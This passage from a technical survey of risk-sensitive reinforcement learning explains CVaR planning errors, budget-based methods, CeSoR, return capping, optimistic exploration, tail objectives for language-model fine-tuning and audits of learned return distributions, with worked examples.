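Here p_s is the true probability of reaching state s, and q_s is the distorted one. The q_s sum to 1, and each is at most p_s/α. For a₁ at α = 0.7, the adversary raises the probability of s₂ to 5/7, and the formula gives the correct value, (2/7) × (−50) + (5/7) × 10 ≈ −7.1.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, built a planning method on this formula:

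1. Add the current risk level to the state, starting from α.
2. For every state and every level on a grid between 0 and 1, store the best CVaR that the agent can get from there.
3. For each action in an earlier state, find the distortion q that gives the lowest weighted sum of the stored values, where each next state has its own new level α_s.
4. Take the action for which this lowest sum is highest.

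The method was attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the rewards, and because one table seemed to give the best policy for every starting α. Other researchers extended or applied it, including to motion planning for automated vehicles.

In 2023, Hau and colleagues proved that the method can give wrong answers however fine the grid is. At α = 0.5 in their problem, the adversary may give s₁ any probability q between 0 and 1, and the risk level in s₁ is then also q. The weighted sum depends on q and on the action in s₁:

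| q | Sum with a₁ | Sum with a₂ | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest value that the adversary can force on it. That is −14 for a₁, at q = 0.4, and 0 for a₂, at q = 1, so the best attainable CVaR is 0. The method takes the higher of the two sums for each q and then looks for the lowest of those, which is 4. In symbols, it replaces

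max over policies of min over q

with

min over q of max over policies.

The swap lets the agent see the distortion before it acts. It can choose a₂ when q = 0.4 and a₁ when q = 1, so the adversary can never fully exploit either choice. A real agent in s₁ has to choose one action without seeing the distortion first, and its worst runs follow from that action.

Swapping the order can only raise the result, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. In this problem, the two actions tie at the level the method selects, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of a₂ still acts correctly. Hau and colleagues also give a version with three actions in which the method chooses a bad policy. It calculates a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0, and it never selects the third action, which would give 50. Changing the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large.

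Pflug and Pichler's formula is still correct for evaluating a policy that does not depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. A similar formula that others proposed for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed.

### Where the error comes from

Godbout and Durand asked what goes wrong inside the policy that the method returns. They call the difference between its reported value and its true static CVaR the evaluation gap, and they prove that the gap is never negative. It is zero exactly when the agent can assign a risk level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold together:

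- The levels match the distortion that is truly worst for the policy over whole runs.
- At each step, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level, weighted by their true probabilities.
- At each level, the policy takes the action that it actually took in the run.

In the two-action problem at α = 0.5, the method's policy takes a₂ in s₁ at levels up to 0.6 (if ties go to a₂) and a₁ at higher levels. The reported value uses level 0.6, so the agent takes a₂. But under a₂, the worst half of all runs consists of every run through s₁, which requires a level of 1, and at that level the policy would have taken a₁. No level meets all three conditions, and the gap is 4.

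Godbout and Durand also showed that a single policy, indexed by its current risk level, cannot always be best for every starting α. In the version with three actions, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ with a current level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training for one chosen α instead. They still see practical value in a grid that runs from 0 to 1 in every problem, and leave open whether one can detect a gap without first working out the worst distortion over whole runs. An operator with a good simulator can use a simpler check, which is to run the policy many times, compute its CVaR from the returns, and distrust the method if its reported value is clearly higher.

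VaR escapes the problem because its formula contains no adversary. Hau and colleagues prove that

VaR_α(G) = max over levels α_s of min over states s of VaR_{α_s}(G | s), where Σ p_s α_s ≤ α.

In this formula, α is the allowed probability of missing a target, and the agent chooses how to divide it among the states. Take a target of 10 at α = 0.3. In s₂ the agent always meets the target. In s₁, action a₁ misses it with probability 0.4, which uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the allowance, while a₂ always misses it and would use 0.5. The agent therefore takes a₁ and has a VaR of 10. The levels and the policy are both chosen by maximisation, so the order of the two choices does not affect the result. However, VaR still does not reflect the size of the worst losses.

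### Keeping count of the reward

A correct method for static CVaR had existed since 2011, when Bäuerle and Ott published *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. It starts from the threshold form of CVaR, where the score is z minus 1/α times the expected shortfall below z, and maximises this score over both the threshold z and the policy. These are again two maximisations, so their order does not matter. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below z. To do that it needs to know how far it still is from the threshold, a number that many papers call the budget, b. The method works as follows:

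1. Set b to z at the start of the run.
2. After each reward r, change b to (b − r)/γ. Dividing by γ converts what is still missing into the units of the next step, where rewards count for less.
3. At the end of the run, charge the agent b if b is positive and nothing otherwise.
4. Treat the state and the budget together as one enlarged state, and use ordinary dynamic programming to find the action with the lowest expected charge for every combination.
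5. Calculate the score from the start for every z, and keep the z with the highest score.

In Hau and colleagues' problem, suppose α = 0.7 and the threshold z is 10. In s₁, a₂ falls short of the threshold by 10, while a₁ falls short by 60 with probability 0.4, for an average shortfall of 24, so the agent takes a₂. In s₂ there is no shortfall. The score is 10 − (0.5 × 10)/0.7 ≈ 2.9. With z = 100, the agent would take a₁ and the score would be about −7.1. No threshold gives a higher score than z = 10, so the method finds the right plan. It also gives the correct value, 0, at α = 0.5.

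The budget makes the agent keep to its plan. When it reaches s₁, its budget is still 10, and a₂ is still the better action. An agent that recalculated there would in effect raise its threshold to 100, which would make a₁ look attractive.

Past luck therefore affects what the agent does next, and a CVaR agent stops being cautious after very good or very bad luck, which a designer may not want. Suppose the agent in s₁ had already collected 200 with a threshold of 10. It could not fall short even if it then lost 50, so the method ranks a₁ and a₂ equally. After very bad luck, the budget may be larger than anything the agent can still earn. Minimising the expected shortfall is then the same as maximising the mean, so the agent takes the gamble. A designer can break ties by adding some weight on the mean, but keeping the agent cautious after very bad luck requires a different objective or a separate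 constraint.

The agent also has to observe its rewards after deployment, or its budget will be wrong. The main computational difficulty is that the budget is continuous, and repeated division by γ can make it grow without limit when γ is below 1. Supporters of the changing risk level cited this as the reason to avoid budgets.

### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in Bäuerle and Ott's version. First, the agent gets no feedback until the final charge, which never comes in an endless run. Second, repeated updates lead to the right answer only if they start from a narrow class of unbounded functions. Tables and typical learning algorithms work with bounded functions, and the equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which contains no information about what to do.

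Their remedy is to pay the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall. In terms of the budget, the new reward is

max(0, b) − max(0, b − r).

Suppose the rewards are 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros forever, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0. The budget goes from 0 to −2, then to 2, and the new rewards are 0, −1 and 1. The first is 0 because the agent was already at the threshold. The agent is then penalised for falling below the threshold and rewarded for recovering part of the shortfall. The discounted sum of the new rewards is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is the amount by which the run's return falls short of 0. In general, the sum equals the starting shortfall minus the final one, so this reward leads to the same best policy as the penalty at the end. It is an instance of the reward based on change in utility that Ávila Pires and colleagues analysed.

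With this reward, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ from any bounded starting point. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, budgets beyond r_max/(1 − γ) in either direction make no difference, so a finite grid covers all the relevant values. When all rewards are zero or negative, rounding the budget in one direction gives a lower limit on the best CVaR, and rounding it in the other gives an upper limit. With a grid spacing of Δ, each limit is within

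γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the true value. (Subtracting a constant from every reward makes them all negative without changing the best policy.) Suppose γ = 0.95, rewards are at most 10 in size and Δ = 0.01. The grid then needs about 40,000 budgets for every state, and the limits are within 3.8 of the truth at α = 0.05 but only within 19 at α = 0.01. Small risk levels need much finer grids.

The budget also lets the agent learn more from each experience. After observing a reward, the agent can calculate how every possible budget would have changed, so it can use one real transition to update its estimates for all budgets at that state and action. A single training run then covers every α. This does not contradict Godbout and Durand's result, which concerns policies indexed by the risk level. Here, each α has its own starting threshold, and the agent's later choices depend on the budget.

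Muni and colleagues tested their planning and learning algorithms on a grid where a robot loses 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 budget values, trained each algorithm ten times and simulated 10,000 runs of each resulting policy, for values of α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the bad tail of the returns shrank and the robot entered fewer craters. At small α, both algorithms had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two algorithms' results were close except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route and the learning algorithm became more erratic. The upper and lower limits moved closer together as the grid of budget values became finer, as the theory predicts. The experiments used tables, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

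### Learning the tail's probability and its size separately

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, also start from Bäuerle and Ott's budget and also give the agent a signal at every step, but they split the shortfall into two parts. For each state, budget and action, their agent learns

- g, the probability that the remaining return will be at or below the budget, and
- f, the average of the remaining return when runs that end above the budget count as zero.

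The expected shortfall equals g·b − f, so the agent takes the action with the highest f − g·b. In s₁ with a budget of 10, action a₁ has g = 0.4 and f = 0.4 × (−50) = −20, which gives −24. Action a₂ has g = 1 and f = 0, which gives −10. These are the earlier shortfalls with the sign reversed.

Both quantities have simple recursions. The probability g is the average of its value at the next step, and f is the average of the next step's f plus the product of the current reward and the next step's g. Each reward therefore counts in proportion to the chance that the run will end in the tail. Kim and Min argue that g is easier to learn, because an agent can estimate a probability fairly steadily even when the few losses it has seen vary widely in size. Their proofs require that runs have limited length and that returns have a continuous distribution, so that no single return has positive probability.

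Kim and Min first tested their method on a small decision tree. The agent receives a random first reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1), then has up to two chances to stop and take a guaranteed amount instead of continuing to gamble. Always gambling gives the best mean, 5.0, but a CVaR of only 1.96 at α = 0.1. The best policy for CVaR stops at the first chance if the first reward was −0.2 or less, and at the second if the total so far is 1.1 or less. A rule that ignored past rewards could not do this. The optimal CVaR is 2.50, and the learned policy reached 2.45, about nine-tenths of the possible improvement over always gambling. Ordinary Q-learning with a budget and a charge at the end varied a lot between trials and settled on a worse policy, although they note that it would also find the best policy under ideal conditions.

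The second, harder test used a grid of 8 by 10 squares in which an intended move succeeded with probability 0.7. The reward was about 50 for reaching the goal, about −50 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for every other move. At α = 0.1, the risk-neutral policy had a CVaR of −58.37, the learned policy −55.84 and the best possible policy −53.34, so the algorithm achieved about half of the possible improvement.

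To get this result, Kim and Min first trained the two functions on a risk-neutral policy. During training they also varied the starting budget at random, so that the agent experienced both bold and cautious behaviour. Agents whose functions started from zero did not find a good route, even with the random budgets.

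## Training a cautious policy from rare bad outcomes

Kim and Min's agent needed risk-neutral training first because of a problem that affects most training on the tail. An agent can learn from every run when improving its mean return, but only from the worst runs when improving its CVaR. Those runs are few, and early in training they may all be failures that give no information about a better strategy.

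### The gradient of CVaR

Many agents with neural networks learn by policy gradients. The network's weights θ determine the probability π_θ(a | s) of each action, and the algorithm repeatedly changes θ in the direction that improves the objective fastest. For the mean return, that direction is

∇E[G] = E[G · D], where D = Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

D is a sum over the steps of a run, and it points in the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. The update therefore favours the actions of runs with high returns.

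For CVaR, the derivation starts from the threshold form, z − (1/α) E[max(0, z − G)], with z at its best value, the VaR. Because z is already at a maximum, a tiny change in it has no first-order effect, so only the expectation needs differentiating:

∇CVaR_α(G) = −(1/α) E[max(0, z − G) · D].

In practice, the algorithm estimates z from a batch of N runs and averages over the same batch. Runs that return z or more have no shortfall, so they don't contribute to the update. The update makes the actions in the other runs less likely, in proportion to each run's shortfall. At α = 0.05, it discards 95 of every 100 runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size at αN, which is four runs for a batch of 400 at α = 0.01.

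Suppose the delivery vehicle takes each of its two routes half the time. The crash probability is then 0.01 per trip, and at α = 0.05 the VaR is 7, so only crashes contribute to the gradient. A batch of 100 trips has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash, and the vehicle learns nothing from such a batch. When a crash occurs, its shortfall of 97 produces a large update.

### Blindness to success

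Small samples slow learning, but a second problem can stop it altogether. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call it blindness to success. Their main example is the Guarded Maze, where the agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard demands a payment in 20 per cent of runs, averaging 32 when it is demanded. The expected payment is only 6.4, so the short path has the best mean return. But in the worst 5 per cent of runs on that path the payment averages about 76, so the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

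An agent that reaches neither the target nor the guard receives a return of −32. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 5 per cent. In most updates, all of the worst runs had a return of exactly −32, so the VaR was also −32, every shortfall was zero, and the policy did not change.

Greenberg and colleagues use the term "tail barrier" for such a block of identical worst returns. If the block covers a fraction β of all runs, and β is greater than α, then the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

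n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400 runs, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. Escape requires a batch that happens to have so few failures that the VaR rises above −32. Larger batches make this less likely, so collecting more data per update doesn't help. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that theorists often overlook the vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards. If the failures differ slightly, the gradient is not exactly zero, but following it mostly makes the failures slightly less severe.

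### Easing into caution and sampling hard conditions

The remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose, CeSoR, starts training with a relaxed risk level. At update m out of M, it uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m / (0.8M)),

which falls steadily from 1 to the target α over the first 80 per cent of training. Early updates therefore include nearly all runs, and the agent can learn from its successes.

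CeSoR also samples difficult conditions more often. In the maze, the conditions are whether a guard appears and how much the guard charges. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw 20 per cent of the runs from the ordinary conditions and the rest from an adjusted distribution.
2. Find the runs with the worst returns and shift the adjusted distribution towards their conditions.
3. Weight each run by the ratio of its conditions' ordinary probability to their adjusted probability.

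For example, if the adjusted distribution raises the probability of a guard from 0.2 to 0.6, each run with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and each run without one gets a weight of 2. Runs with a guard then make up the original 20% of the batch by weight, but the batch has about three times as many examples of what guards do as it would without the adjustment.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were combined. With the relaxed risk level but ordinary sampling, it learned the short path and stayed with it. With the adjusted sampling but a fixed α, it still failed to learn from good strategies. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the relaxed level exposes the agent to good strategies while the sampler preserves its caution. However, exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average. The sampler probably helps because it makes estimates of the tail less noisy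 and because the algorithm limits the weights, which leaves the worst conditions somewhat overrepresented.

The second test was a driving game at α = 0.01. The agent followed an erratic car for 30 seconds, seeing its position with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The leading car chose a new action 20 times per run and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4 per cent of runs contained an emergency stop. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. The CeSoR agent kept a larger distance from the leading car and used the accelerator and brake less often. The standard CVaR method, which optimises only CVaR, had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent.

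In the third test, allocating servers to user requests, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more when demand surged, while the standard CVaR method ran eight at all times.

CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions. A simulator provides this control, and a company collecting real driving data could choose to drive at riskier hours. The schedule for α′ is a rule of thumb. The method also works only with policy gradients, although Greenberg and colleagues found similar limitations in distributional methods.

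### Capping good runs instead of discarding them

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Return Capping* that an agent trained this way may get stuck with the risk-neutral policy if the cautious one is very different. They keep the target α throughout and use every run, but replace each run's return G with min(G, C), where C is a cap. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR.

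The threshold form explains why. Since min(G, C) = C − max(0, C − G), raising the average capped return is the same as reducing the expected shortfall below C. But the agent learns differently, because a successful run now scores C. This can be higher than the usual score predicted by a network, in which case the update makes the run's actions more likely.

The right cap isn't known in advance, so the algorithm moves C towards the VaR of recent runs but keeps it above a minimum. The designer sets this minimum slightly higher than the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In the Guarded Maze, a minimum of −30 would be enough to separate runs that reach the target from those that return −32. A minimum above the best policy's VaR would invalidate the proof, and an extremely high one would make the algorithm optimise the ordinary mean.

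One of the test environments is a betting game with 16 tokens, six bets and a 0.8 chance of winning each. Betting everything every time gives the highest average return but loses everything in about 74 per cent of runs. Mead and colleagues report consistently better results than their baselines, a risk-neutral agent and two CVaR policy-gradient methods. The baselines did not include CeSoR, so the results do not show which of the two methods is better.

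More recent methods change the learning signal in other ways. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds a term based on the gradient of a quantile. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which is about deciding when to stop, combines a gradually falling risk level with a soft penalty and estimates the quantile directly from each batch. Muni and colleagues present their reward for each change in the shortfall as a way to avoid both caps and risk schedules.

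### Why caution gets in the way of exploration

All of these remedies assume that the agent sometimes finds a good strategy by chance, but a cautious agent may not. If it underestimates a danger, it will eventually run into it and correct the estimate, whereas overestimating a danger keeps it away from the experience it would need to correct the error.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by being optimistic about actions the agent has rarely tried. If the agent has tried an action n times, the method moves a probability of c/√n from the worst end of that action's estimated return distribution to the best possible return, where the constant c sets the degree of optimism. The agent then picks the action whose altered distribution has the highest CVaR.

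If c = 0.1, α = 0.1, and the agent's estimate for the short delivery route is correct, then after 25 trips the method moves a probability of 0.02, which removes the crash from the distribution. The short route scores 10, so the agent deliberately chooses this dangerous road over the detour. After 100 trips, half of the crash probability is back and the score is 0, so the agent becomes cautious and takes the detour.

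Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a large enough c, the altered distribution overestimates the true CVaR with high probability. The proof does not cover an agent that improves its policy as it learns. In simulations of machine replacement, HIV treatment and type 1 diabetes, their agent found policies with a good CVaR at α = 0.25 much faster than agents that explored by taking random actions. For diabetes, they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others.

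McCarthy and colleagues extend the idea to problems with a limit on the CVaR of cost. Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains several networks from different random starting weights to predict reward and cost. Disagreement among the networks suggests that the agent has little experience of an action. To choose an exploratory action, ORAC

1. adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward,
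2. subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from each predicted quantile of the cost, and computes the CVaR of cost from the results, and
3. shifts the policy's usual action towards higher reward and lower cost, up to a maximum distance that shrinks to zero during training.

The weight on cost in the last step starts from the learned Lagrange multiplier. It falls when the optimistic cost is under the budget and rises when that cost is over.

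In McCarthy and colleagues' version of the Guarded Maze, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5 at α = 0.05. They trained each algorithm ten times, for 500,000 steps each time. When the guard appeared with probability 0.15, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs, and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, the method it builds on, found it in six. Both cautious algorithms did worse when the probability was 0.1, finding it in eight and three runs respectively. In all of these runs, the maze had a small reward in one corner, which the designers added to help agents explore the long path after early ones had failed to.

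The gains were smaller in other tasks, so optimism seems to help most when the safe solution is hard to find. In two robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the differences in reward were mostly within the variation between training runs. At α = 0.25 in the harder task, both cautious algorithms exceeded the limit, with a CVaR of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for the older method. In a task where a building has to store energy for power cuts, ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299 while staying within the limit.

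### Safe after training, or safe during it

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a policy that is safe at deployment. CeSoR's sampler is even designed to make emergency stops more frequent during training. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for problems where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

Faster learning can still reduce harm during training. In the diabetes simulator, Keramati and colleagues measured the share of training episodes in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously low or high. Compared with random exploration, optimistic exploration reduced this share from 11.2 to 4.2 per cent for one patient, from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent for another and from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent for the third. The first patient was still endangered in about one episode out of 24, which no hospital would accept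 in a treatment programme.

Other methods protect the agent during training by blocking or interrupting dangerous actions. According to McCarthy and colleagues, these methods rely on strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or access to a policy that is already safe. Without either, the practical choice is to train in a simulator, but then the policy's safety depends on whether the simulator includes the real dangers.

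### Tail objectives for language models

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it without drifting far from its original behaviour. The usual objective is the average score. Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR in 2024, but their method needs a separate model for each α.

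Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input. For each prompt, the algorithm samples several answers and applies the threshold form of CVaR to their scores, with a second network predicting the threshold. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table compares it with two fixed-α models on harmlessness and on writing positive film reviews, where higher scores are better:

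| Training | Harmlessness, tested at α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model matched or slightly beat both fixed models. On harmlessness, training on the worst tenth of answers had no visible downside, since it also gave better results at α = 0.8. On film reviews there seems to be a trade-off, although scores varied a lot between training runs. When Liu and colleagues had a larger language model judge the answers, its judgments slightly favored models trained separately for each test level.

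The randomness in this CVaR comes only from sampling answers. The objective averages over prompts, so if one prompt in a thousand always leads to a harmful answer, it gets only a thousandth of the weight. The reward model is fixed, and if it gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer never enters the tail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

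Very rare harmful answers may also never appear in the sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this with a learned sampler that produces low-scoring answers more often. CeSoR uses the same idea when it increases the number of guards.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tail objective to improve mathematical reasoning rather than safety. Its baseline, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, so it learns nothing from a question when all the answers are wrong, a problem that resembles a tail barrier. RiskPO groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to the lowest fifth of bundle scores and ignores differences among the highest fifth. The randomness comes from the choice of questions and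 the sampled answers, while a fixed rule checks whether each answer is correct.

With models of 1.5 billion parameters, RiskPO averaged 46.65 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.41 for GRPO and 43.87 for DAPO, the strongest baseline. Some of the gaps amount to only a few questions, such as the lead over DAPO of two questions out of 30 on the 2024 AIME competition. A version that favoured the highest scores improved faster for the first 50 updates, then levelled off at about 54 per cent on an easier benchmark, where the version that favoured the lowest scores reached 56. Focusing on failures made this model explore more, because it kept trying varied answers to questions it had not yet solved. It could keep failing without harm because a wrong answer to a practice question wastes only computing time.

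## Do learned distributions report real risk?

An agent that maximises CVaR depends on the lowest part of its learned return distribution. A high score is little evidence that this part is right, because an agent can score well with accurate means alone. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) reports an experiment in which one training objective could make the learned distribution collapse while its mean stayed about as good as the means from methods that fitted the distribution well. Checking the lowest part requires comparing the learned distribution with real returns.

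### What quantile learning converges to

Learned distributions contain some error even in the easiest setting, where the policy is fixed and a table stores m quantiles for each state. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) proved that quantile learning in this setting converges to a fixed point, which is a set of quantiles that stays the same after a Bellman update once the result is reduced to m quantiles. There may be several fixed points, and they generally differ from the true distribution because each reduction loses some detail and the losses build up.

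In their example, the agent moves at random between two states, with a reward of 2 in the first and −1 in the second, and γ = 0.9. With m = 2, the fixed point for the first state assigns probability one half to a return of 20. The agent could earn 20 only by staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero. The error arises because the upper quantile is updated from itself through θ = 2 + 0.9θ, which gives θ = 20. With m = 100, the overall fit is very good, but one quantile is still at 20. If every reward changed sign, that quantile would be the lowest, and the CVaR at α = 0.01 would be −20, a return the agent has no chance of getting.

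Rowland and colleagues also prove that the Wasserstein distance W₁ between a fixed point and the true distribution is at most

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ)),

where V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible returns. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 51, the limit is about 98, while the returns themselves can only range from 0 to 100. The limit describes the worst case, and it does shrink as m grows. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, add a rate: after T updates of every state, the remaining distance to the fixed point is roughly proportional to √(m/T). Doubling the number of quantiles therefore takes about twice as many updates for the same precision. Their proof assumes smooth reward distributions and a simulator that can sample every state at every update. Neither proof covers a neural network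 whose policy keeps changing.

### How to test a predicted trade-off

Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested such networks directly. The audit looks for states where the choice of risk measure could matter. It scores each state by

excess = W₁(G₁, G₂) − |E[G₁] − E[G₂]|,

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two actions with the highest learned means. The excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, and then no monotone risk measure ranks it lower. A positive excess means that each action is better at some quantiles, so there is a trade-off and a cautious agent may choose differently from a risk-neutral one.

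The short delivery route returns 3 more than the detour at 98 per cent of the quantiles and 97 less at the other 2 per cent. The distance is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 97 = 4.88 and the means differ by 1, so the excess is 3.88. If the detour returned 12 instead of 7, the detour would return more at every quantile, so the distance and the difference in means would both be 4 and the excess would be zero.

For each trained agent, the audit works as follows:

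1. Collect 2,000 different states from the agent's play and rank them by the learned excess.
2. Select 49 states from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2 per cent.
3. Restart the simulator from saved copies of each state, 2,000 times for each of the two actions. Force that action first and let the agent play on as usual.
4. Compute the excess again from the returns of these runs.

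Prasad counts a trade-off as confirmed if the measured excess is larger than chance would produce. To estimate the effect of chance, he repeatedly splits the returns of a single action into two random halves and computes the excess between them. He counts a predicted trade-off as refuted if the learned excess is above the 97.5th percentile of the values he gets by resampling the simulated returns. He corrects both tests for the large number of states, aiming to keep false positives to 10 per cent of the positive results. In many states, the trade-off is neither confirmed nor refuted, since a very small prediction is hard to disprove.

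Two earlier versions of the audit produced convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every restart played out identically and all the predicted risk looked false. The second used only 200 restarts and a fixed threshold of 0.05. In one highly variable state, two samples of that size from the same distribution had an average excess of about 0.07, and noise made two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs look real.

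### Mostly false alarms

Prasad trained 33 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Fifteen used QR-DQN, nine used C51 and nine used IQN. The games include real chance, such as objects that appear at random. The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs that the audit refuted, and the correlation between the learned and measured excess:

| Algorithm | Game | Refuted, top 2% of ranking | Refuted, rest | Correlation |
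|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

After the correction, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The clearest errors came from Breakout states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the network predicted wide distributions with an excess of up to 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's top 2 per cent in Breakout.

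Longer training did not remove the errors. In Breakout, 81 per cent of QR-DQN's top predictions were refuted after 500,000 training steps and 83 per cent after three million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents that differed only in their random seed also predicted trade-offs in different places. For a typical top prediction by one agent, the others predicted an excess only 3.8 per cent as large.

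This disagreement suggests that much of the predicted spread comes from training rather than the game. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a method for separating chance in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data. The fixed points of quantile learning cannot fully explain the problem, because C51 had it too and does not learn quantiles. Prasad instead points to a feature shared by all three algorithms, a neural network that learns from its own estimates while its policy changes.

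### A corridor with known risk

An audit that confirms no trade-offs might be unable to detect real ones. Prasad therefore built RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor where the agent chooses SAFE or GAMBLE at each step. SAFE always gives a reward of 0.5. GAMBLE gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability, where g varies from step to step between 0 and 2, and the agent can see every g. The two actions have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk whenever g is above zero.

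Here the audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97 per cent), and the four exceptions were states with g = 0. The correlation between learned and measured excess was 0.92, and choosing by the learned CVaR gave the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time. In a second version with g between 0 and 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96 per cent of the real trade-offs at every level of g down to 0.05.

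QR-DQN can therefore learn real differences in risk, at least when they are visible and nearby. It ranked these differences better than it measured them. At g = 0.4, the average learned excess was 0.165, compared with a measured excess of 0.350. This error is tolerable when an agent only has to choose the safer action, but it may not be when the agent has to keep its CVaR above a fixed limit.

### Following the learned CVaR

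Prasad next asked whether the learned distributions would help an agent choose the safer action in MinAtar. This test used states from the top 2 per cent in which the two actions had clearly different true CVaRs at α = 0.1. The table shows how often the action with the higher learned CVaR was truly safer, with the figure for the action with the higher learned mean in brackets:

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
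|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% (44%) | 34% (63%) | 52% (48%) |
| C51 | 65% (71%) | 28% (56%) | 36% (57%) |
| IQN | 79% (42%) | 51% (49%) | 47% (73%) |

For QR-DQN, using the learned CVaR cut the average loss of CVaR, compared with the best choice, from 1.36 to 0.20 in Breakout but raised it from 0.30 to 0.65 in Seaquest. The samples are small, with 14 to 35 states per game for QR-DQN and C51, so the individual percentages are uncertain. Nothing in the network's output showed that the learned CVaR would help in one game and do harm in the other, which makes it difficult to use in practice.

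Even the success in Breakout may have little to do with risk. The audit found no confirmed trade-offs, so in most of these states one action was probably better, or at least no worse, at nearly every quantile. The action with the higher true CVaR would usually also have the higher true mean. The learned lower quantiles may have identified the better overall action more reliably than the learned mean did.

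### Why the repairs failed

Training an agent to choose actions by CVaR did not help. With QR-DQN at α = 0.25, the audit refuted 88 to 98 per cent of the top predictions and confirmed none. The agent still learns from its own estimated quantiles, so a false tail affects its actions as well as its predictions.

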